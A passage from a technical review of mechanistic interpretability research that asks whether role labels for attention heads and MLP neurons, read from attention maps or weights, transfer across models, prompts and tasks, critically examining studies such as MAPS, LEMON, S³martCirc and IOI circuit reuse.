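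2. They take the logarithm of every attention value. This keeps the order of the values but shrinks the gap between the few tokens that receive most of the attention and the rest. An identical system trained without this step failed to restore the hidden parts.
3. They cut each map into squares of 32 by 32. A token in StarCoder2 can't attend to later tokens, so they drop the squares above the diagonal, which leaves 36. They hide half of these.
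4. An encoder turns the visible squares into an internal code, and a decoder uses the code to draw the hidden ones. Training on 72 million maps reduces the reconstruction error.
5. The encoder can now summarise any map in 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues compute these summaries for 10,000 inputs on each of 11 tasks and group similar ones into clusters.

To test transfer, they ran each encoder-decoder pair on maps from the other two models. The table gives the reconstruction loss in thousandths. The percentages, calculated from those losses, compare each pair with the one trained on maps from the model it was tested on.

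| Trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 (+9%) | 9.53 (+26%) |
| 7B | 7.55 (+7%) | 7.17 | 9.29 (+22%) |
| 15B | 9.57 (+35%) | 10.05 (+40%) | 7.59 |

Katzy and colleagues describe this as generalising to unseen models "with minimal degradation". That description fits transfer between the 3B and 7B models, but transfer to or from the 15B model raises the loss by 22% to 40%. They note that the losses are often within one standard deviation of each other. But the standard deviation, about 2 to 4 thousandths, presumably reflects how much single maps differ in difficulty, and two averages can lie within that range and still differ reliably. On each of the two smaller models, the system trained on 15B also has a loss more than one standard deviation above that of the system trained on the model itself, if the standard deviation is taken from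 that second system (2.12 thousandths in both cases).

The loss measures reconstruction, not the accuracy of role labels. When the loss is 40% higher, every cluster might stay the same or many might change, and the table can't show which. All three models belong to one family, and all the text is Java.

AP-MAE doesn't produce a shared set of roles either. The 15B model alone yields 211 million maps, too many to cluster together, so Katzy and colleagues clustered each head's maps separately. Cluster 2 of one head is therefore unrelated to cluster 2 of another, in the same model or elsewhere. The clusters show how a single head's pattern varies from input to input, and many heads, especially in the 7B model, vary widely. Someone still has to name the clusters. Katzy and colleagues liken one diagonal pattern, concentrated on the few preceding tokens, to an induction head, but they judged this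 by eye, and a prefix-matching test would be much better evidence. They also note that the same square motif at two scales ended up in different clusters, because the encoder treats a map as one whole image.

The patterns have some connection with what the model computes. A second classifier, given only the cluster each head fell into, was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, about whether StarCoder2's answer was correct, on data where half the answers were correct. The most informative heads differed between tasks. Switching off a few of them gave a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts at predicting the end of a line, but switching off too many destroyed performance. Katzy and colleagues trained a separate classifier of this second kind for each task, and its inputs are tied to the individual heads of one model, so it can't be applied to another model.

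### Two fixed templates in 17 models

A simpler design comes closer to testing whether a classifier of heads transfers. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) derived two attention templates from one model and compared them, unchanged, with every head in other models. The models had to continue eight abstract patterns, each with seven visible elements, such as A A A B A A A, where the answer is B. Words or symbols took the place of the letters.

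Pinier and colleagues built the templates from Llama-3.1-70B. They picked the 20 heads whose outputs most resembled human brain activity on the same task and clustered them by where they attended. Nine heads attended more to the symbol that occurs only once, and seven attended more to repeated symbols. The average profiles of these two groups became the "novelty" and "repetition" templates.

Several steps deal with the differences between models described above. Every word had to be a single token in the model's own tokenizer. For each head, Pinier and colleagues took the attention from the last position of the prompt to the seven sequence elements, averaged it over 25 examples of each pattern, and rescaled the seven values to sum to one. The rescaling removes the effect of any attention the head gives to an attention sink elsewhere in the prompt. They then subtracted each position's average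 across the eight patterns, so that a general tendency to attend to, say, the last element doesn't count. The resulting 8 × 7 table is the head's profile. A head counts as a "carrier" of a template if the correlation between its profile and the template is at least 0.5.

The same templates and cutoff were applied to 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. The 17 include Llama-3.1-70B itself and several close relatives. On average, 17.5% of all heads were repetition carriers and 46.7% were novelty carriers. Because the novelty label fits nearly half the heads, it gives little information about any one of them. The two templates are also nearly opposite (heads' scores on them have a correlation of −0.83), so the classifier mostly places heads along a single dimension.

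Pinier and colleagues checked the result by clustering each model's 20 most brain-like heads again without the templates. Among the three largest clusters, they found a novelty-like profile in all 17 models and a repetition-like one in 13. This is good evidence that the profiles recur and aren't just a product of the templates. The repetition result is more informative than the novelty result, because 20 heads chosen at random would include only three or four repetition carriers but about nine novelty carriers.

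Agreement on individual heads was weaker. Among the same 20 heads, those that carried a template and those in the best-matching cluster shared about 74% of their combined members on average, and for each template the two groups were identical in only 4 of the 17 models. Choosing the best-matching cluster afterwards also raises this average overlap.

Pinier and colleagues note that the names describe what heads attend to, not what they compute. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that occurs once is also the correct answer, so a "novelty" head may attend to it because it is the odd one out or because it is the answer. Ablation suggests that many of these heads contribute little to the task. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 most novelty-like heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. Removing repetition heads lowered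 accuracy more than removing random heads, by up to 11.2 percentage points on average across the 17 models. The templates therefore still describe where heads attend when transferred, but only the repetition template also identifies heads that matter more than average.

### Making the roles more general

Another way to get labels that apply everywhere is to make them coarser. In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) argue that roles such as "name mover" are too closely tied to one task to be useful in an automatic method. They instead label a component *functional* if it transforms its input and *passthrough* if it mostly passes it on.

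Their measure uses activations instead of attention maps, but it also works with T-by-T tables. Let X hold the vectors that enter a component, one per token, and Y the vectors that leave it. Sim(X) is the table of cosine similarities between every pair of tokens, with the diagonal set to zero. Then

FI(X, Y) = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If two tokens have a similarity of 0.8 before the component and 0.8 after it, FI is 0. If the similarity drops to 0.2, FI is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

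S³martCirc learns three weights for each component, for "unimportant", "passthrough" and "functional". It alternates between finding components that matter for the task and assigning their roles. In the second step it minimises

−*c*_f · FI − *c*_p / FI

where *c*_f and *c*_p are the functional and passthrough weights. The formula favours "functional" when FI is greater than 1/FI, which means when FI is above 1. So there is a fixed threshold here too, though Zheng and colleagues don't present it as one.

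The measure is awkward for attention heads because it compares the same positions before and after, while heads move information between positions. Suppose the first two of three tokens have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs 0.1. A head copies each token's vector, unchanged, to the next position, and the first token attends to itself. The new similarities are 1 for the first two positions and 0.9 for the other pairs. This gives an FI of about 1.25, so the formula classifies the head as functional even though it has only passed information along. Real vectors may rarely be arranged like this, and S³martCirc did label a known previous-token head as passthrough. The measure is cruder still for a single MLP neuron, because its output for each token is one number, and scaling that to length 1 leaves only the sign.

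Coarse labels also group together heads that an interpreter would want to distinguish. In the IOI circuit, Zheng and colleagues label both previous-token heads and S-inhibition heads "passthrough". They also label both name movers and negative name movers "functional", although the two have opposite effects on the output, so the label doesn't predict what removing a head would do.

There is little evidence that the labels themselves are correct. On a task where GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms, S³martCirc found four of the eight heads in a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Two of them have a clear role, and both received the expected label. The other two can play either of two roles, depending on the intervention, and S³martCirc labelled one passthrough and the other functional. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the heads do several jobs. That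 may be right, but it means the labels can be checked on only two heads.

Zheng and colleagues also ran S³martCirc on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Removing the components it chose for the IOI task cut accuracy by 69% in Llama, with large differences between runs, and by 100% in Qwen. These results show that the components matter, but not that their labels are correct. They also don't show whether a trained classifier transfers, because S³martCirc keeps the same formula but learns new weights for each model and task. The roles are general in that every component can have one, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a component may get different labels on different tasks.

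### A detector that ignores head order

The best evidence that something learned from attention maps can work on a new model comes from work on a different problem, hallucination detection. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads a language model's attention maps and flags hallucinations, here mostly statements that the supplied text doesn't support. The monitor classifies the model's output and doesn't label heads.

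Bar-Shalom and colleagues first showed that a monitor tied to specific head positions can't transfer between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, even though both models have 32 layers of 32 heads. They took an attention ratio that others had proposed for spotting hallucinations and computed it for every head in both models on the same hallucinated word. The correlation between the ratios of heads at matching positions was 0.04.

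LEMON's architecture removes the problem because its output stays the same when the heads within any layer are reordered or the layers are shifted in a cycle. Reordering heads is an exact symmetry of transformers. Treating cyclic layer shifts as a symmetry is only a useful assumption, since layers run in a fixed order, but it stops the monitor from relying on absolute layer numbers.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LEMON on five language models, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each of the six had been the test model. The score is the AUC, the percent chance that LEMON ranks a random hallucinated token above a random non-hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50.

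| Monitor | Mean AUC on held-out models |
|---|---|
| LEMON, same update applied to each head separately | 69.4 |
| LEMON, with information mixed across heads and layers | 67.8 |
| First version, without token probabilities | 65.6 |
| Token probabilities only, without attention | 64.5 |
| Simple baseline from token probabilities | 59.8 |
| LEMON without the built-in symmetries | 58.7 |
| Attention ratio, after matching heads between models | 57.1 |

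Building the symmetries into the network raises the score by about nine points over an otherwise similar network without them, and works much better than trying to match up heads first. The six trained monitors also outperformed the simple baseline on ten further models and two new datasets, with a mean AUC of 67.7 against 53.8. The gain was smaller for predicting whether a jailbreak prompt would succeed, at 65.0 against 58.5 for the best alternative.

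These scores are moderate, and attention only partly explains them. LEMON also receives the probability the model gave to each token, and a version with those probabilities but without attention reached 64.5, nearly as high as the version with attention but without probabilities. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, produced the hallucination labels for three of the six models, with a manual audit.

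The order of the heads can mislead a classifier when its inputs include a head's index or the whole grid of heads, as with the correctness predictor that Katzy and colleagues built. A role classifier that takes one attention map at a time as input, like Kovaleva's, isn't affected by the order. LEMON's best version for hallucinations applies the same learned function to every head before combining the results. This is encouraging because such a function has to respond to patterns that mean something similar in different models. Whether these patterns correspond to roles that a person would recognise is unknown.

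### No direct test on held-out models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a classifier on labelled head roles in some models and reported its accuracy on the heads of models left out of training. Whether learned classifiers transfer therefore has no direct answer yet.

Several studies come close to testing whether these classifiers transfer. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used a head detector on 180 small models trained on strings of brackets, and predicted that models with a detected "hierarchical" head would apply a nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. The prediction had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68, so nearly all models with a detected head followed the rule, but so did many models without one. The study predicted the behaviour of whole models, and did not check the head labels against an independent standard.

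*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, an interactive research project, uses hand-made features of attention patterns to place heads from several models in a common space. Users can see where known classes of heads fall, which is a good starting point for a transfer test, but the project gives no accuracy for held-out models. Two other studies use weights instead of attention patterns. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports one number that correlates with the induction score in four models. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of three small character-level models, and its answers included the measured copying head in all 15 runs. Claude wasn't trained on labelled heads for this task, so the study doesn't test whether a role classifier fitted to some models works on others.

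A shortage of labels probably explains much of the gap. The IOI circuit provides 26 labelled heads in one model, and testing a classifier on a second model would require a separate circuit analysis of that model. Labelling heads with hand-written scores takes far less work, but if a classifier is trained and tested on those labels, the test can only show how well it reproduces the scores, including their mistakes.

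Pooling labels from different studies isn't a simple solution either, because the one-position confusion over induction targets affects labels too. The "induction score" in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token. The study separately counts heads with the usual induction pattern, and finds 100 among the 1,088 heads across its models at a threshold of 0.15. A classifier trained on the "induction score" would look wrong on any model labeled by the usual definition.

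## Reading a head's role from its weights

Attention maps are computed from particular texts, so labels based on them depend on which texts the researcher chose. A head's weights are the same for every input, so a classifier that uses them could in principle label every head of a new model without running it. But one model's weights have no fixed relation to another's, even when both models do the same thing.

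### Why raw weights don't line up

Suppose one model uses the 17th number of its residual-stream vectors to mark that a token is a name, and another uses the 300th. Neither choice is better, because swapping the two positions in every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves a model's output unchanged.

The same is true of rotations, which can spread the mark over hundreds of numbers. Write a token's vector as a row *x*, and let W be a head's output-value matrix, so that the head writes *x*W. Now rotate the whole stream with a matrix R, replacing *x* with *x*R and W with RᵀWR. The head writes

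*x*R · RᵀWR = *x*WR

which is the old output in the new coordinates. Every entry of W may have changed, but the head does the same job.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, lists further changes of this kind. A head's queries and keys can rotate together, and so can its values and outputs. The neurons in an MLP block can swap places. If they use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights also changes nothing. (Rotating the stream is an exact symmetry only after some adjustment of the normalisation steps between blocks.)

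Training seems to pick among these equivalent coordinates more or less at random. McCann took nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds and fitted the rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. A sparse autoencoder (a small network that breaks activations into features) trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than predicting their average would. With the rotation applied, it worked almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

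This repair requires activations from both models, and the models must have the same width. Pythia-70m's vectors have 512 numbers and GPT-2 small's have 768, so no rotation can map one model's vectors to the other's.

### Turning weights into a table of tokens

The usual remedy is to express a head's weights in terms of something both models share, which is words. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and U the unembedding, with one column per token. Then

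M = E W U

is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row *s* and column *t* estimates how much the head raises the logit of *t* when it attends to *s*. The width has disappeared. So has the rotation, because E becomes ER and U becomes RᵀU, and the Rs cancel.

Elhage and colleagues proposed reading the weights this way, and Wang and colleagues used a version of the method to confirm that their name movers copy names. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned it into a general role classifier called MAPS.

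1. Build M for every head. In most models they first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP block.
2. Choose a relation and list word pairs that express it, such as France and Paris for "country to capital". They prepared 20 relations, including translations, past tenses and first letters. For name copying, each name is paired with itself.
3. For each pair (*s*, *t*), check whether *t* is among the *k* highest entries in row *s*. The head's score is the share of pairs that pass.
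4. Label the head with the relation if the score is at least 15%.

Here is part of a made-up table for a head and three names, with one ordinary word for comparison:

| Attended token | Mary | John | Anna | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| John | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With *k* = 1, Mary and John pass, but Anna fails because the highest entry in Anna's row is John. The score is 2/3, well above 15%, so the head counts as a name copier. With *k* = 2, Anna passes too and the score is 1.

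MAPS detects suppression by using the lowest entries in each row instead of the highest. For this head, none of the three names' diagonal entries is the lowest in its row, so the suppression score is 0 with *k* = 1. A negative name mover would have its lowest entries on the diagonal. MAPS can therefore separate name movers from negative name movers, which is hard for classifiers that use only attention.

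The 15% threshold is lenient, since a head needs to copy only 20 of the 132 names on GPT-2's list. To check that passing it was still meaningful, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

### The extra name copiers in GPT-2 small

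In GPT-2 small, MAPS labelled all three name movers from the IOI circuit as name copiers and both negative name movers as name suppressors. It also labelled 21 other heads as name copiers, including six of the eight backup name movers.

MAPS finds every name mover, but it flags 24 heads in total, a sixth of the model's heads. Only 9 of the 24 match the IOI labels, even if the six backups count as correct.

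Whether the other 15 heads are false positives depends on which role the label is supposed to name. Elhelo and Geva forced these heads to attend to a name and found a correlation of 0.94 between their outputs and the score from the weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because once attention is forced, a head's output depends on little besides the output-value matrix, which MAPS already used to compute the score. The result mainly confirms that a bare embedding closely approximates the vector the head receives in a real text.

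Head 8.11 provides better evidence, because its attention was left free. Its score from the weights is 0.88. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted that name 23% of the time. On a prompt that repeats two names and then gives a third to be repeated, it promoted the third name 92% of the time. So 8.11 does copy names in some contexts.

I would call these heads correct detections of name *copying* and unconfirmed detections of name *moving*.

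A name mover also has to attend to a name in the prompt, and MAPS doesn't test that. Removing these heads on tasks other than IOI would show how often a model relies on them.

The results for GPT-2 medium are similar. MAPS recovered the heads that an earlier circuit study had described as moving names or colours or had linked to capital cities. MAPS also flagged 31 other name-copying heads and 15 other capital-city heads.

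### MAPS across model families

Elhelo and Geva applied MAPS to six larger models from four families. They removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on a task that needs that relation. The table shows name copying in the five models with ablation results.

| Model | Heads labelled | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
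| GPT-2 XL | 71 | 133 | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 27 | 143 | 100% | 3% | 99% |
| Pythia 12B | 23 | 150 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 70 | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 14 | 205 | 99% | 5% | 100% |

The score clearly identifies heads that matter for copying names in all three families. But the ablations removed heads with any score above zero, up to a limit, which is many more than the 15% threshold labels. In Llama-3.1 8B, they removed 70 heads, though only 3 carry the label. The experiment therefore supports the ranking but provides little evidence about the threshold.

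Results were weaker for other relations. Removing 154 "noun to pronoun" heads from Llama-3.1 70B left its accuracy at 98%, while removing 105 from Pythia 12B cut accuracy from 88% to 46%.

The classifier also needed some adjustment between models. Llama's vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the others, and often contains several versions of a word. Elhelo and Geva therefore raised *k* from 1 to 3 for copying and from 10 to 25 for most other relations. They also skipped the first MLP block in Llama-3.1 70B because that gave better results. The threshold stayed the same, but the classifier didn't quite transfer without refitting, and the different settings make the head counts hard to compare between models.

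Elhelo and Geva report that the best head for a relation scores about equally high in different models, and they see this as support for universality. The pattern holds better for some relations than others. For "country to capital", the best head scores 0.97 or 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and both Pythia models, but 0.49 in Llama-3.1 8B. For "word to first letter", the best score is 0.32 in GPT-2 XL and 0.95 in Llama-3.1 70B.

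In the Llama models, heads in the same group often received the same label. These heads share their value weights, so their tables have a common factor. Counting them as independent discoveries would exaggerate how common a role is.

MAPS can also work without a list of relations. It finds the 30 tokens that a head's matrix amplifies most, takes the five highest entries in each token's row, and prompts GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B, for example, maps weeks to months and months to years. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

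The true share is probably closer to half. Five graduate students checked 272 of these heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see.

### Overlap between heads' subspaces

Weights can also show which heads are likely to pass information to each other. Each head in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and reads its queries, keys and values from other 64-dimensional subspaces. If one head's output subspace overlaps a later head's key subspace, the later head can use what the earlier one wrote.

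Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure this overlap as

PK = Σ cos² θᵢ

where the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces, taken from the best-aligned pair of directions to the worst. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0° and 90°, so PK = 1 + 0 = 1. In such simple cases, PK counts the shared dimensions. For two 64-dimensional subspaces it runs from 0 to 64, and random ones in GPT-2 small would average 64²/768, or about 5.3.

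Rotating the residual stream rotates both subspaces together, so PK does not change. Yamagiwa and colleagues could therefore use the same formula in three models. They tested whether the pairs with the highest PK contained heads with known roles, mostly from the IOI task. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The composition score is an older measure from Elhage and colleagues that gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are large.

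| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.251 | 0.190 |

The advantage over the composition score also holds in both new models, but the scores are low. In GPT-2 small, a quarter of the heads have a known role, so a random ranking should score about 0.25.

PK doesn't show what a head does, and it can't compare a head in GPT-2 with one in BLOOM, because their subspaces lie in different spaces. Sorting heads by role within one model is also difficult with PK. Heads of the same class tend to overlap more, but when Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by overlap, the average precision-recall score for finding same-class pairs was only 0.047. Such pairs are very rare, which makes them hard to find.

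PK is more useful for suggesting which heads to examine. In GPT-2 small, it pointed to head 4.7, whose subspaces overlap with those of many other heads. The head's attention pattern then showed that it mostly attends from each position to itself. Grouped-query attention is a problem here too, because heads that share key and value weights produce ties.

### Sorting neurons by their weights

The same idea works for MLP neurons. In many recent models, each neuron has three weight vectors. For an incoming vector *x*, it computes

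Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*)

and adds that multiple of a third vector, *w*_out, to the residual stream. Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) classifies neurons by the cosine similarities between these vectors. It treats a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5.

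| Output compared with input vector | Output aligned with gate, either sign | Output unrelated to gate |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite direction | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron detects a direction and removes it. The conditional versions do this only when the gate detects a different direction. Cosines don't depend on rotation or the order of the neurons, so the same rule and threshold can be applied to any model with gated neurons.

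Gerstner and Schütze applied it to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, conditional enrichment dominated the input-related classes in the early-middle layers, and the last layers tended towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction they also read, and more than 80% of those were conditional enrichment neurons.

This pattern is unusually consistent, but it doesn't extend to older designs. Previous work on GPT-2, whose neurons have no gate, found what Gerstner and Schütze call depletion neurons mostly in the earlier layers. Work on OPT, which is also ungated, also found early neurons that suppress the tokens they detect, but didn't classify them by weights.

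The classes describe the geometry of a neuron's weights, so its effect can differ from its label. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B usually suppresses "again". But when "again" is already a weak candidate, the gate's input falls just below zero, where Swish is slightly negative, so the neuron promotes "again" instead. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help recall facts, but they hadn't yet tested this with ablation.

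### Decompiling whole transformers

A more ambitious approach trains a network to take all of a transformer's weights as input and output the program that the transformer runs. Labels are again scarce, since nobody has thousands of trained transformers with known programs.

The compiler Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by working in the other direction. It takes a program in RASP, a small language designed to mirror transformers, and constructs weights that carry it out. A "select" and "aggregate" pair in RASP becomes an attention head, and an operation on single positions becomes an MLP block. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1, and a head then averages the marks.

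Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs and compiled them. They then trained an encoder-decoder transformer to recover each program from its weight matrices. On 1,000 new programs of 5 to 12 lines, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. (A figure of 30% exact matches comes from an easier test, in which the decompiler received the correct beginning of the program at every step.)

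The new test programs came from the same random generator as the training set. In a sample of 10,000 training programs, about 60% computed the same function as at least one other program, so many of the test programs probably computed the same function as a program in the training set.

None of this has been shown to work on ordinarily trained transformers. Thurnherr and Riesen didn't test their decompiler on any, and they note that compiled weights are sparse and orderly, while trained weights are dense. Tracr also reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, so its compiled models lack the arbitrary rotations that McCann found between seeds. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) outlined steps from compiled models towards arbitrary ones, and Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training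 on compiled models that gradient descent has compressed, which should be more realistic.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled ordinarily trained transformers without using a learned decompiler. They rewrote the model's weights as a very long program whose variables refer to tokens and positions, much as MAPS translates weights into tokens. Then they deleted every part that didn't affect the model's answers and, where they could, replaced the remaining matrices with simple rules. This reduced the program for one four-layer model from 16 million lines to three.

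The models were small, and each had learned a single task, such as sorting or copying. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. Where at least one model could also handle longer inputs than it had trained on, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. They failed on all six tasks and languages where no model could handle longer inputs.

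The method recovered the induction circuit, as two attention steps in a short program, from a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens. This is a strong result because nobody specified that circuit in advance. But the pruning relies on running the model, so the method doesn't work from weights alone. Huang and colleagues also haven't applied it to language models.

### What the weights leave out

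MAPS uses only a head's output-value weights, so it can't identify a role defined by position. A previous-token head and an induction head might both copy whatever they attend to, in which case their tables could look the same.

Reading the query-key weights as well would help only partly. Those weights determine how well two vectors match, but the share of attention also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a matching score of 3 and nine other tokens a score of 0. After the exponential step that turns scores into shares, "Mary" receives e³/(e³ + 9), or 69% of the attention. With the same weights, that share falls to 42% if one of the nine is another name that also scores 3.

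In Elhelo and Geva's experiments on GPT-2 XL, name-copying scores computed from the weights had a correlation of 0.97 with what heads wrote when they could attend only to the name. When the heads attended freely, the correlation fell to 0.70. It fell from 0.94 to 0.62 in Pythia 6.9B but stayed at 0.95 in Llama-3.1 8B.

In the IOI circuit, the vectors being matched also depend on the prompt, because the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend. The weights of head 9.9 show that it will copy whichever name it attends to, but that name depends on the sentence and on how earlier heads have processed it.

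## Do role labels hold across prompts and tasks in one model?

A new prompt or task is the mildest shift a role label can face. Comparisons of circuits for different tasks suggest that many labels still hold after this shift. Studies of the same heads on ordinary text and checks on how reproducible the labels are have been less encouraging.

### IOI and Colored Objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the IOI task with Colored Objects. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 medium after confirming that it also has the IOI circuit.

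The sentences look nothing alike, but both tasks involve finding a repeated word and copying one of several candidates. Path patching showed how GPT-2 medium handles Colored Objects:

1. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" in the question has occurred before.
2. "Content gatherer" heads carry information about the question, mainly the word "pencil", to the last position.
3. Mover heads attend from the last position to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most.

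In Colored Objects, the first and third steps use mostly the same heads as in IOI. In the second step, content gatherers steer the movers towards the right colour, whereas IOI's inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) are in both. The other seven are three inhibition heads and a negative mover, which matter only for IOI, and three content gatherers, which matter only for Colored Objects.

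Causal evidence supports the content gatherer label. Blocking the labelled heads' attention to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, roughly what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

In larger models, the two tasks share fewer of their most important heads. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task, five are the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But Merullo and colleagues found that four of GPT-2 XL's IOI heads act as movers on both IOI and Colored Objects, and one as a negative mover. A head can therefore keep its role on a new task even if it is not among the most important heads there.

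### Repairing the Colored Objects circuit

On Colored Objects, the three inhibition heads attend to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, so they don't single out the wrong colours. They even do slight harm, since replacing their output with output from another prompt increased the model's preference for the right colour by 1% to 3%.

GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong.

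This isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know which colours are wrong. Part of the gain is also little evidence of whether the circuit transfers. A negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours lowers their logits almost directly. This change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%.

The 81.5% result for the inhibition heads alone is more informative, because those heads work mainly through the movers. After the intervention, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

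The inhibition heads can therefore still inhibit on the new task, but GPT-2 medium doesn't use them effectively. A detector that tests what a head *can* do would label them the same way on both tasks, while one that relies on ablation would find them only on IOI.

### IOI prompts with both names repeated

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) kept the IOI task but changed the prompts. Their DoubleIO variant inserts a phrase such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so that both names appear twice. In TripleIO, "Mary" appears three times.

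GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time on DoubleIO, where both names repeat. The IOI circuit supposedly finds the repeated name and suppresses it, so it should fail on these prompts. The table shows the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Newly traced circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | — |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
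| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on both variants, which is a bad sign because a circuit is meant to explain what the model does. Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to how researchers test a circuit alone, which is by replacing everything outside it with averages. Here, that removed the paths that carry the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. The heads could then detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit suppressed "John" and got the answer right.

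The new circuits traced for the two variants both contain all 26 heads of the original. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 connections to the original 110, and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, so the original connections make up 92% and 85% of the totals. This is good evidence that the heads keep their roles when the prompt changes slightly.

Some of the labels need adjusting, though. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the last "Mary" and the last "John", so Nainani and colleagues call the class simply "inhibition heads". Previous-token head 2.2 favours whichever name comes first in the prompt, with normalised attention back to that name averaging about 0.57, against 0.27 for the other name. Under a rule requiring a score above 0.5, this head would count as a previous-token head only at the first name.

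Larger changes to the prompt make transfer less reliable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the complexity and syntax of several tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI. In 86 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit from one variant worked on the other but not the reverse. Median overlap, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, was nearly the same for these pairs (0.55) as for pairs that worked both ways (0.54). Labels from one prompt template may therefore leave out heads that the same task needs on another.

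### Shared roles, or heads that every task needs?

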